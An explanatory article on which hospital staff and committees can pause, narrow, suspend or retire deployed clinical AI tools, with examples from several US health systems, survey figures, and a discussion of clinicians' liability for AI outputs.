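# Who can stop a clinical AI tool inside a hospital

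## What does it mean to pause a clinical AI tool?

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a statistical or machine-learned model to produce something hospital staff use in patient care, such as a risk score, a mark on a scan or a draft note. Pausing a tool means narrowing or suspending its use for everyone who works with it. A doctor who dismisses an alert for one patient because it seems wrong has not paused the tool, since the software keeps working as before for all the others. Pause authority is the recognised power to pause a deployed tool without first getting another body's consent.

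Large hospital groups run many clinical AI tools at once. CommonSpirit Health, a US chain of more than 150 hospitals, has about 250 in use, according to a list from the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review cited in iccn's *the deployment has already happened*.

### Five kinds of tool

A risk score runs inside the electronic health record, the software in which staff order drugs and write notes. Epic Systems, a US supplier of this software, offers a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100, and an alert appears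 when the score passes the hospital's threshold. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients at the four health systems in the study went on to develop sepsis.

Imaging triage software analyses scans before a radiologist does and moves suspicious ones up the queue. Some NHS hospitals routinely use one such product, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, for chest X-rays. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports the LungIMPACT trial, in which images went to the company's cloud service without patients' names and came back to the local image archive with marks and a classification. On intervention days, the radiologists' worklist also received a notification for each suspected abnormality.

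An ambient scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts the visit note. Kaiser Permanente uses ambient scribes in forty hospitals across eight states, according to the list relayed by iccn. The signing clinician is the doctor, nurse or other professional who accepts the tool's output, or signs a note or order based on it, and is accountable for it.

A record summariser condenses a long chart, so a doctor who takes over a patient on the twelfth day of a stay might read a one-page summary instead of several hundred notes. Summarisers and scribes commonly use large language models. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), warns that these models can invent facts and present them with authority regardless of the uncertainty.

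An AI agent might call patients the day after discharge, ask about pain and fever, and pass worrying answers to a nurse. Joyce and colleagues note that staff may review an agent's output only when it crosses a risk threshold. On most calls, then, nobody can correct the agent's mistakes before the patient hears them.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a tool's performance caused by changes in patients, data or practice. It can make a tool that passed its checks at launch perform worse, even if no one has altered the tool. In radiology, the causes listed in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* are shifts in the patient population, new scanners, and revised diagnostic criteria or reporting standards.

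The cause of a problem can lie outside the software. In April 2023, staff at Mayo Clinic began overriding one warning far more often than before. The warning flagged patients who were under the wrong isolation precautions for an infection. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical reviewers found no error in the warning's logic and no change to its build. However, Mayo had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time, and interviews suggested this was one of several factors. The warning appears to follow fixed rules rather than use a learned model, but the same kind of change could affect a learned model.

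Drift in a learned model may also be harder to see. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* quotes a hospital quality leader who expects reliability to decline gradually, leading to missed patient deterioration or unnecessary tests without a clear failure, so someone has to be looking for it. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes review committees that work well before launch, but much less certainty about who checks the same tool eighteen months later. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Mayo's radiology team, which has released 17 algorithms of its own since 2019, increased its monitoring of them only recently.

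### From override to retirement

In an override, a clinician disregards one output for one patient while the tool keeps running. If a doctor closes a sepsis alert, for example, the model scores the same patient again fifteen minutes later, and a colleague two beds away may also get an alert. Even a large number of overrides does not stop a tool. Al Wahsh and colleagues found eight high-volume alerts at Mayo that staff overrode about 95% of the time, at a steady rate over six months.

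Some hospitals also let staff mute alerts for a few hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated an eight-hour mute with data from three hospitals near Boston. With muting, the model's score for separating patients about to develop sepsis from the rest fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was probably because false alarms early in a stay had silenced alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend silencing strategies to reduce the number of alerts. The Boston result is not conclusive, because it comes from a preprint on a version of the model without local tuning, but a hospital would do well to test a mute before relying on it.

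A personal opt-out removes the tool from one clinician's work. This is easy with an AI scribe, because the doctor can leave the recorder off and type instead without colleagues noticing. Alerts may offer no such choice. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 clinicians and managers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and some clinicians wished they could choose which alerts to see or turn some off. A radiologist also cannot easily opt out alone if the software has already reordered the department's shared queue.

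Narrowing keeps a tool running for fewer patients, units, users or functions, or at a different alert threshold. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiology committee that limits a tool for detecting brain bleeds to certain patient groups. For everyone else, staff return within the hour to the fallback, the way they work while the tool is off. A new threshold, by contrast, affects every patient on the ward. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a threshold copied from another hospital could silence far more alerts than intended.

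In silent mode the tool keeps running, but the people who give care do not see its outputs. Hospitals use it mainly to test tools before launch; at Brigham, staff run new alerts silently for a few weeks first. Hospitals can also use it when retiring a tool. When the four health systems in the sepsis study changed to the new model, they kept computing the old scores in the background, which allowed a comparison on the same patients. While a sepsis tool is silent, nurses get no alerts from it and have to pick out sepsis from vital signs, blood results and how the patient looks. Analysts still collect the scores and can check whether a repair has worked, but the hospital then holds warnings, some of them correct, that nobody at the bedside can see. Silent mode makes little sense for a scribe, since it would mean recording patients for a note that no clinician reads.

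Suspension takes a tool out of use but leaves open its return, and every user switches to the fallback at once. Doctors without a scribe type their notes and may run late. Nurses take over the agent's calls, or nobody makes them. Without triage, radiologists read scans in order of arrival or by the urgency the referring doctor gave them, and the delay can be serious. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes weaker evidence from a single centre, where the average stay for patients with brain bleeds was 10.9 days before the hospital adopted Aidoc, a triage product, and 9.6 days afterwards. That comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed. A hospital could make up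 part of the loss by having doctors phone about urgent scans, but it needs to arrange this beforehand. Joyce and colleagues therefore want the plan to include a substitute workflow before a tool goes live.

Retirement, or decommissioning, takes a tool out of use for good. The first hour looks like a suspension, but more work follows. *Decommission*, Australian government guidance that is not specific to hospitals, covers the entire production system and warns that failing to close it down properly could lead to unauthorised access or a data breach.

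Published guidance differs on whether to recalibrate a tool, which means refitting its model to current patients, before or after pausing it. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, lists recalibration before restricted use, temporary suspension and withdrawal. The playbook of the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) begins with the pause and recalibrates afterwards. Pausing first is safer when a wrong output can hurt someone during recalibration, provided the fallback is sound.

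### How staff carry out a stop

A sepsis tool in the record system has a model that computes scores and an alert that fires when a score passes the threshold. To stop the alert, an analyst in the information systems department edits one of the settings that Al Wahsh and colleagues describe, such as the trigger rule, the form of display, or the users, locations and services that the alert targets. Removing one ward from the list of locations stops the alert on that ward only. Changing the display from a pop-up to hidden puts the alert into silent mode. The analyst then tests the edit, moves it to the live system and confirms that the pop-up has gone. The score may still show elsewhere, such as in a column of the ward's patient list, until someone removes it there too.

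For a tool that analyzes images, the switch can be a routing rule, which controls which scans reach the algorithm. *Bringing AI to the clinic* (Leiner, Bennink and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform at Utrecht's university hospital. When a scan is finished, the hospital information system sends the platform a message. The platform checks the labels attached to the images, and if they match a rule, it fetches the images from the archive, runs the algorithm and returns the result to the archive or the worklist. One rule, for an algorithm that measures brain volume, admits only brain MRI scans from patients aged 18 or over, and only if the scan description contains "3D" and "T1".

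On a platform with this design, an administrator can limit a tool's use by tightening a condition. They can suspend the tool by disabling the rule or stopping the algorithm's software. If they instead cut the path back to the archive and worklist, the tool keeps running but its results don't reach either one. The Utrecht platform also keeps older versions of each algorithm, so staff can go back one version if an update caused the problem. None of these steps removes marks already in the archive.

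Scribes and summarisers usually run only when a user opens them, so an administrator can stop them by withdrawing access from one person, a department or all users. Joyce and colleagues suggest withdrawing an individual's access for serious misuse. Withdrawing access does not stop a risk score or triage program that runs in the background with nobody logged in.

If a tool runs on the vendor's servers, as qXR does, the hospital can stop sending it data or ask the vendor to act. To do the latter, the tool's owner contacts the vendor, who disables the account, turns off a function or restores an earlier version. How quickly this happens may depend on the contract. Someone at the hospital then checks that outputs have stopped. Agents need particular care because calls the vendor has already scheduled may still go out after the hospital cuts the data feed. DHInsights reports that some AI features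 arrive inside software the hospital already runs, without going through a committee. The hospital may have no way to turn these features off itself.

Users have to be told that the tool has been stopped, however it was stopped. A nurse who does not know that the sepsis alert is off may take the lack of alerts to mean that no patient is showing signs of sepsis.

### Who decides and who holds the switch

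Titles vary between hospitals, and small ones combine several of these posts.

- The governing board carries final responsibility for the hospital and appoints its chief executive.
- The chief executive runs the hospital and its budget within the limits the board sets.
- The chief medical officer is the senior doctor in management and oversees the quality and safety of medical care.
- The chief information officer runs the IT department, whose analysts configure the record system.
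- The chief medical information officer, usually a doctor, works between the clinicians and the IT department.
- The organised medical staff is the self-governing body of doctors and other practitioners whom a US hospital has authorised to treat patients there.
- A department head runs one service, such as radiology, and may be the tool owner, the named person or department answerable for a tool's use.
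- An AI committee reviews proposed tools and sometimes follows them after launch. It may be an advisory body, which can recommend a stop but depends on another body to carry it out.
- The vendor supplies and updates the tool, and in many cases hosts it.

One person may have the right to stop a tool while another has the technical ability to do so. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between whether an overseer is able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and whether the action is available and workable in the situation. In their radiology example, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and informs the digital team and the vendor.

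At Brigham, separating the ability to remove an alert from the authority to do so slows routine changes. The information systems team builds and maintains the alerts, and each month it reviews those with very low acceptance, usually 1% or less. It has the technical means to remove them, but it asks the governance group that approved the alert to decide. Khan and Schnipper report that these groups are often reluctant because they had usually recommended the alert. The hospital removes between zero and two of its thousands of alerts each month. The only member of the information systems team in the study described changes that took months as one committee referred them to another. This evidence covers routine maintenance at one hospital, mostly of ordinary alerts, and an emergency might go faster.

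Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have a business owner who knows the clinical work, a technology owner who knows the software, even when a vendor supplies it, and a named person accountable for final safety decisions. Naming these people does not settle whether any of them may pause the tool at night, before a committee meets. A charter, policy or law can settle this by granting standing authority, which is authority to pause the tool that is given in advance rather than requested case by case.

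## Who can suspend a tool in hospitals today?

Published hospital rules on AI mostly cover whether to launch a tool. Among eight US hospitals and health systems with public accounts of how they govern AI, from Duke to a small hospital in rural Vermont, only Nebraska Medicine has a text that provides for suspending a tool already in use. That text is not entirely clear about who makes the decision.

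### Nebraska's AI Oversight Committee

The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) took effect in June 2026 and applies to the university's medical campus, its hospital partner Nebraska Medicine and several affiliated practices. It covers AI that the institution builds or buys, including AI functions inside larger products such as the record system. It excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so it would cover a sepsis score but probably not a warning like Mayo's isolation alert.

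Hospital leaders may set up AI councils or working groups, but these bodies only advise and coordinate. Under the policy, they "do not independently approve, authorize, or deploy individual AI systems". Decisions about patient safety stay with established clinical governance, meaning the committees and leaders already responsible for the quality of care.

Staff can send concerns to the policy's AI Oversight Committee, which also approves changes to the policy's principles and responds to problems that others escalate to it. The policy does not define the committee, list its members, set a quorum or specify whether the committee is one of the advisory bodies.

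The committee chooses its response to a problem based on the problem's severity, risk and impact. It may respond by asking for more monitoring, requiring a repair, referring the matter elsewhere, or "temporarily suspending or restricting" use of the tool. It may also recommend that the responsible authority retire the tool. But operational, clinical, compliance or executive bodies carry out "final decisions and enforcement actions".

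The policy can be read in two ways. The committee may have pause authority, with the other bodies only carrying out its decision to suspend a tool. The wording gives this reading some support, since the committee "recommends" retirement but the policy uses no such word for suspension. Alternatively, the committee may only propose a suspension and leave the final decision to the responsible body, which would make its role advisory, as it is for retirement. The phrase "final decisions" fits this second reading better. The difference matters most when the department that uses the tool objects to the suspension, because that department may itself be the responsible operational body.

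Suppose that at two in the morning, after an update, the record summariser starts mixing one patient's drug list into another's, and a doctor on the ward notices. She can ignore the summary for her own patient, but colleagues on other wards keep reading theirs. The policy requires her to report the problem promptly through the safety reporting system or the information security channel. Someone then sorts the report and passes it to the right area, such as information security, privacy or patient safety.

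The policy sets no deadline for that step and names no one on call. It does not specify whether the committee's chair may act before the members meet, or whether a suspension takes effect while another body considers it. The doctor's own conclusion that the summaries are unsafe is not enough either, because the policy assigns that judgement to clinical governance processes and not to end users "acting alone". An analyst on call could withdraw access for all users, but the policy does not specify whose instruction is enough to do so.

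The hospital may have answered these questions elsewhere, for example in its procedures for IT failures. The policy also calls for an inventory of AI systems, with an IT owner, an operational owner and, where applicable, a responsible decision-making body for each. If the summariser's entry includes names and phone numbers, the analyst will know whom to call. But the policy doesn't expressly give those owners the power to suspend a tool, and the person who answers may still want to ask someone else.

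### Michigan's monthly vote

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital group, has a committee with more influence before launch but no stated power afterwards. Its *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* provides for a vote to endorse or defer a proposed tool. Representatives of at least six of the nine voting units must be present, and all voting members present must agree. The units include nursing, pathology and radiology informatics (which adapt software to clinical work), the chief medical office, ethics and the IT department. Lawyers and compliance staff attend as guests when the committee needs them.

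For a new model, the committee first decides whether the hospital should build it and run it in silent mode. After six months in silent mode, the committee decides whether the model is fit for clinical use. The IT department seeks the committee's guidance before committing staff and money, although another committee handles requests for extra funding. Sponsors "should" seek an endorsement before a tool enters a clinical workflow, which is weaker than a requirement.

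The charter gives no one the power to suspend, restrict or retire a running tool. The committee meets once a month for an hour and a half and may schedule additional meetings on special topics. The co-chairs can also send recommendations to the IT committee above them. A chair worried about a tool could use both routes, but they would produce only a recommendation.

The charter also doesn't include a way to withdraw an endorsement. The unanimity rule lets a single dissenting unit hold up a tool before launch, but if the members used their ordinary vote to withdraw an endorsement, the rule would work against caution, because a single dissenting unit could keep the tool running. For example, if eight units wanted to withdraw the endorsement of a triage program and radiology objected, the motion would fail.

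Michigan may still be able to stop a tool quickly. The chief medical information officer is one of the committee's two executive sponsors, and the IT department has its own process for handling incidents. Either could probably get a faulty tool taken offline, but they would be relying on their position or technical access. A department that disagreed could not tell from the charter whether they had the right to do it.

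### Who has the last word

*AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024) describes how hospitals decide whether to launch or decommission a tool. It draws on work with a group from six US health systems, including Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Kaiser Permanente, and on interviews with others. Some systems leave the decision to whoever pays for the tool from their budget. Others give it to the review team or a larger governance group, and some reserve it wholly or partly for senior executives.

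A department head who holds the budget knows the work and can decide without a meeting, but may have asked for the tool. Khan and Schnipper found that at Brigham, the groups that had recommended an alert were often reluctant to remove it. A central committee is more detached from the tool but has to meet before it can act. Executives can give an order that every department must follow, and a hospital can usually reach one at night, but they depend on other people to tell them whether the tool is at fault.

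Some of the governance groups in the study could veto a tool, while others could only make recommendations. According to Parker and colleagues, when a committee recommends against a tool because of specific risks but decision-makers call it a high priority, the committee may be given the job of reducing those risks with the developer or the tool's internal owner. Its members then help launch a tool they advised against. An advisory body that wanted to suspend a live tool could likewise be overruled, with more monitoring as the compromise.

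In large hospital chains, the decision may also be made far from the ward. Parker and colleagues found that some chains reviewed tools centrally but left the final choice to local sites, while others governed shared software centrally and let departments govern their own tools. In a chain of the second kind, a hospital might be free to suspend its radiology department's program but have to ask head office before suspending a shared sepsis score.

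*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a multi-site US health system in which radiologists and IT staff form a steering committee under the chair of radiology and the chief information officer. This arrangement would suit stopping a tool quickly, provided the two leaders had agreed beforehand whether either may act alone.

### Other published arrangements

Duke's oversight programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS), is one of the better documented. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* (2022) describes an expert group that reviews, approves and manages predictive models. At that time the group oversaw 52 algorithms, and three specialised subcommittees helped to monitor them, according to Duke AI Health. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists the co-chairs as a vice dean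 for data science and the chief quality officer of Duke's health technology division. Duke Health now describes a registry and a series of evaluation checkpoints that continue after launch. The committee can presumably object to a tool's continued use at these later checkpoints, but the programme's public description does not expressly give it the power to suspend a tool.

Duke is more specific than Nebraska's policy about what happens after a safety report and who takes part in the review. Joyce and colleagues explain that staff can flag AI involvement in the ordinary reporting system. An AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team then join the usual review, together with the tool's clinical owner and model owner. The two owners carry out any remedy the review calls for, and severe events go to the leaders of AI governance "in a timely fashion". This account does not establish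 whether the clinical owner may suspend the tool before the review begins. The rules may have changed recently, since Duke Health's *News & Events* advertised a webinar in March 2026 on updates to ABCDS policy.

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, oversees its clinical AI tools through one steering committee and a sub-committee for each tool. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) report that the sub-committees keep meeting after launch, at intervals that suit the tool. By then, UW Health had deployed ten tools and retired two under this framework. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for tools that worked properly but were no longer needed, so these two cases reveal little about emergencies. They treat removing a faulty tool separately, and they don't include stopping a tool immediately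 between meetings among the committees' duties.

The Wisconsin committee does not necessarily oversee AI in medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is well known. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may also miss AI embedded in a broader product. If such a tool failed, staff would have to find someone else with the authority to stop it.

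At Yale New Haven Health, an advisory committee recommends a proposal for deployment, returns it for refinement, or declines it. In *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance* (Cheney, 2025), the committee's chair, chief digital health officer Lee Schwamm, said that about 15% of the system's digital health applications openly used AI and that the figure could be 60% a year later. If he is right, the system will soon have far more AI tools running than under review at any one time.

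Valley Health System in New Jersey leaves more to its doctors. Its chief medical information officer explains in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?* that an AI task force assesses the risk and makes recommendations, and clinicians decide which products would best serve their patients. But a doctor who rejects a tool has no evident power to stop colleagues from using it.

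Small hospitals have fewer people to do this work. North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, has no chief AI officer and no data science department. Its AI committee recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral, and the tool's business owner later reports results to the committee. Batchelder and Dale add in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* that the hospital re-evaluates tools every year and after major upgrades. They want hospitals to answer "What happens if it fails?", among other questions, but they do not name anyone who would switch off a failing tool. Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article, so their account is likely to be favourable.

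Joyce and colleagues also describe Bryan Health, where five groups each assess proposed tools with twelve questions. A central workgroup combines the answers into a risk profile for the team that will install the tool. As of March 2026, Bryan was still working out criteria for overseeing tools already in use.

| Hospital and source | Who approves a tool | Who may suspend it | Who carries out a stop | Who hears disputes |
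|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska Medicine, University of Nebraska Medical Center | Existing governance bodies; AI councils advise | AI Oversight Committee, but other bodies execute final decisions | Operational, clinical, compliance or executive bodies | Not stated; executives take part in patient safety issues |
| Michigan Medicine | Clinical Intelligence Committee endorses or defers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
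| Duke Health, Duke AI Health and Joyce and colleagues | ABCDS Oversight | Not stated | Clinical and model owners carry out remedies after a safety event | Not stated; severe events go to AI governance leaders |
| UW Health, Liao and colleagues | Steering committee endorses, with a sub-committee for each tool | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; the committee reports to clinical and informatics leaders |
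| Yale New Haven Health, Cheney | Not stated; a committee recommends | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Valley Health System, Becker's Hospital Review | Clinicians choose after advice from a task force | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| North Country Hospital, Batchelder and Dale | AI committee recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; the board has general oversight |
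| Bryan Health, Joyce and colleagues | Not stated; a workgroup supplies a risk profile | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means that the published account doesn't cover the point. The hospital may still have settled it internally, for example with a good night-time procedure in an IT manual that outsiders never see. The sources include a policy in force at Nebraska, a charter at Michigan, and a Wisconsin article by people who built the system it describes, while other entries rest on a single interview. These hospitals are not a representative sample even of the United States, because large academic centres are more likely to publish their rules.

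The column on disputes is nearly as empty as the one on suspension. A chief medical officer might suspend a sepsis tool that the head of the emergency department wants back. Without a known way to settle the disagreement, the outcome may depend on which of them has better access to the chief executive.

### What hospitals report in surveys

Surveys cover far more hospitals but address a different question. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US government's health IT office, analyses the American Hospital Association's IT survey. The survey ran from April to September 2024, and 51% of the hospitals responded. Of the 2,080 hospitals that gave a usable answer, 71% used predictive AI in their record system, up from 66% a year earlier.

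The 2024 survey was the first to ask who in the hospital or health system is accountable for evaluating these models. Respondents could tick several answers, and the results cover 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI:

- 66% named a committee or task force specifically for predictive models
- 60% named division or department leaders
- 56% named a clinical decision support committee or another general committee
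- 55% named a senior executive, such as the chief information officer
- 41% named IT staff
- 3% named none of these

Being accountable for evaluating a model is different from having the authority to pause it. A committee may measure a sepsis score's accuracy every quarter and still have to ask a department head to switch it off. Nebraska could truthfully select several of these answers even though its policy leaves open whether the AI Oversight Committee can suspend a tool on its own. Hospitals named IT staff least often, although IT staff usually make the change that stops a tool. Finding out who has pause authority would require survey questions about who may turn a model off immediately and whose consent they need first.

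Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one accountable party, and over half named three or more. Chang and colleagues liken this to practice in banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the quantitative models. Several reviewers are more likely than one to find a fault, but each may assume that another will order the tool stopped.

Joyce and colleagues judge that clear accountability for individual tools is "often lacking in practice", an informed impression based on a September 2025 workshop and talks with health systems rather than a count. This can be true despite the figures above, because a hospital may have a committee accountable for all its models but nobody accountable for a particular one. Joyce and colleagues want different people to oversee and deploy a tool where possible, and accountability to be reassigned when staff change jobs.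 They also call for plans to pause, refine or decommission a tool in an emergency.

Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can act on it. In the 2024 survey, 58% of hospitals reported monitoring or evaluating all or most of their predictive models after launch, and another 20% reported doing so for some or a few. A further 18% said they did not know. That share is surprisingly large, because the association asks the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer.

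Smaller and poorer hospitals appear to be worse placed to test their models. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey used predictive models. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to test models on their own patients, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' summary, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Nong and colleagues suggest that cost, a lack of technical capacity and a belief that testing is not mandatory may explain why other hospitals do not. System membership also makes the accountability figures harder to interpret. The 2024 survey question referred to the "hospital or health care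 system", so a small hospital may have named a committee at its system's headquarters in another city.

The accountability question covered only predictive models, so it left out scribes and most record summarisers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that in the same 2024 survey, 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals already used generative AI in their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The American Hospital Association (2026) has again included questions on AI adoption and use in this year's survey.

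## Why can the clinician who signs usually not stop the tool?

Hospitals in the 2024 survey named committees, managers and IT staff as accountable for evaluating predictive models, but not the doctors and nurses who act on the scores. The clinician who signs is responsible for each patient and for every output she accepts, but she can only override a faulty tool one patient at a time.

### What stands in the way

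Most clinicians have no access to the settings that analysts use to stop a tool. Robeznieks's *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes* reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, an anaesthesiologist and former president of the American Medical Association (AMA), said he would need to know how to hit the "off" switch if an algorithm controlled a patient's ventilator in his operating room. That is reasonable for a ventilator, which serves one patient. A sepsis model scores patients all over the hospital, so a doctor who switched it off from one ward would affect patients they had never seen. Hospitals have good reason to restrict access to these settings, but the restriction means that a doctor who has found a real fault must first find somebody able to act on it.

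Clinicians also see too few cases to judge a tool. At the thresholds Wong and colleagues studied, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Even if the tool performed exactly as measured, a nurse's last four alerts would all be false 30% to 57% of the time, assuming alerts are independent. Misses are harder to notice because no alert appears for the four in ten sepsis patients the model fails to flag.

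*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about bias. It argues that individual physicians can hardly detect bias case by case, so hospitals should look for it in local test results and in audits of patient subgroups. With a scribe, the vendor may have the best view of recurring mistakes. Abridge, which supplies Kaiser Permanente's scribe, monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments (HealthDay, 2026). A therapist who corrects the same kind of mistake every day sees only her own corrections, so she can't tell how many colleagues are making them too.

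People other than the clinician usually choose the tools. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) begins with Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night, and she has spent the week failing to find anyone on staff who can override the software that sets her schedule. Her story illustrates how hard it can be to find the person in charge, though a composite character can't show how common the problem is.

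Some hospitals let clinicians decline a tool. Duffy, in *One of the world's most prominent hospitals*, quotes Matthew Callstrom, medical director of Mayo Clinic's generative AI programme, who says that physicians who don't want to use a new tool don't have to. Callstrom considers the adoption rate the best measure of how well his team is doing. So where use is voluntary, managers can notice when enough clinicians refuse a tool. But a low adoption rate doesn't show whether the tool is dangerous or just awkward to use, and a risk score that runs in the background has no adoption rate.

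Refusing the tool can also leave a doctor short of time. HealthDay cites a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used scribes most were saving more than half an hour a day after a year. If a department fills that half-hour with another appointment, a doctor who gives up the scribe because of its errors has to type her notes with no time set aside for it. Keeping the tool and checking it properly takes time as well. Pan and colleagues describe a fluent summary that omits a recent change of medication. A doctor can discover the omission only by reading the record, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

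If she reports the problem instead, her concern joins a queue, which has no deadline under Nebraska's policy. The tool keeps producing outputs in the meantime.

### Who answers for harm?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human nearest to a highly automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. They had to take over abruptly when the autopilot disconnected, and they received much of the blame for the crash.

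Tom Lawton, a British intensive care doctor, and colleagues apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). They worry about the common design in which a tool recommends and a clinician decides. Harmed patients can sue the clinician under well-established negligence law, but a claim against the software's developer is less certain to succeed. The clinician may then be held liable for a recommendation whose origins she could not inspect.

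The clinician should arguably still be held responsible, because she can examine the patient, which neither the vendor nor the committee can do, and because a doctor with no liability would have less reason to check what she signs. This works when the error is visible at the bedside and she has time to act on it, but works badly when the error shows only across hundreds of patients. Pan and colleagues propose dividing accountability in proportion to operational control. Physicians would answer for judgements about individual patients, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations. The proposal is based on existing literature and they did not test it in a hospital.

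The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, issued principles that declare physicians liable for harm caused by algorithmic tools, according to Robeznieks. Those principles do not bind courts, which decide separately whether a patient receives damages. Robeznieks also describes a federal anti-discrimination rule that could penalize physicians who rely on tools that cause discriminatory harm. If Pan and colleagues are right about bias, a doctor could face a penalty for a pattern she had no practical way of seeing.

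The AMA objects to this. Ehrenfeld argued that accountability belongs with those best placed to know a tool's risks and reduce them, such as developers or "those mandating physician use of the AI tool". He added that physicians should not be liable when information about a tool's safety is unknown or withheld. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in limiting their liability, but under its test a doctor would still be responsible for accepting an output she had good reason to think was wrong.

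Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed US court decisions on injuries involving software for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). They found few that concerned AI, so the law is largely unsettled and lawyers have to reason from cases about older programs. Courts in malpractice cases usually ask whether the physician acted as a reasonable colleague would have. A patient's lawyer can therefore fault a doctor for following a wrong output or for dismissing a right one. Mello and Guha also treat the chance that someone catches an error before it does harm as one factor in a tool's liability risk, and in practice that person is often the signing clinician.

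In California, a company or hospital being sued cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It may still try to argue that the clinician's failure to override the output was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the injury. If a hospital installed a faulty dosing tool and a doctor accepted a bad dose, a court that agreed with this argument could find the hospital not liable for choosing the tool. A bill, AB 2575, would have barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool, according to the summary published by CalMatters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that his veto message does not discuss this provision, so his view of it is unknown.

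### What happened when staff objected

Nurses can have little freedom to override a sepsis alert, even when they believe it is wrong. In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), Lisa Bannon of the Wall Street Journal described Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood counts. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, and Beebe drew the patient's blood. She could have overridden the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she would have faced discipline if she had turned out to be mistaken.

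Matthew Perrone of the Associated Press reported a more dangerous case in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). A hospital computer system in Henderson, Nevada, flagged a new emergency patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse, Adam Hart, realised that the patient was on dialysis and could not safely take so much. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. A physician then intervened, and the patient received the fluid slowly. The override worked only because a doctor happened to be there, and it did not settle how the next dialysis patient would be treated.

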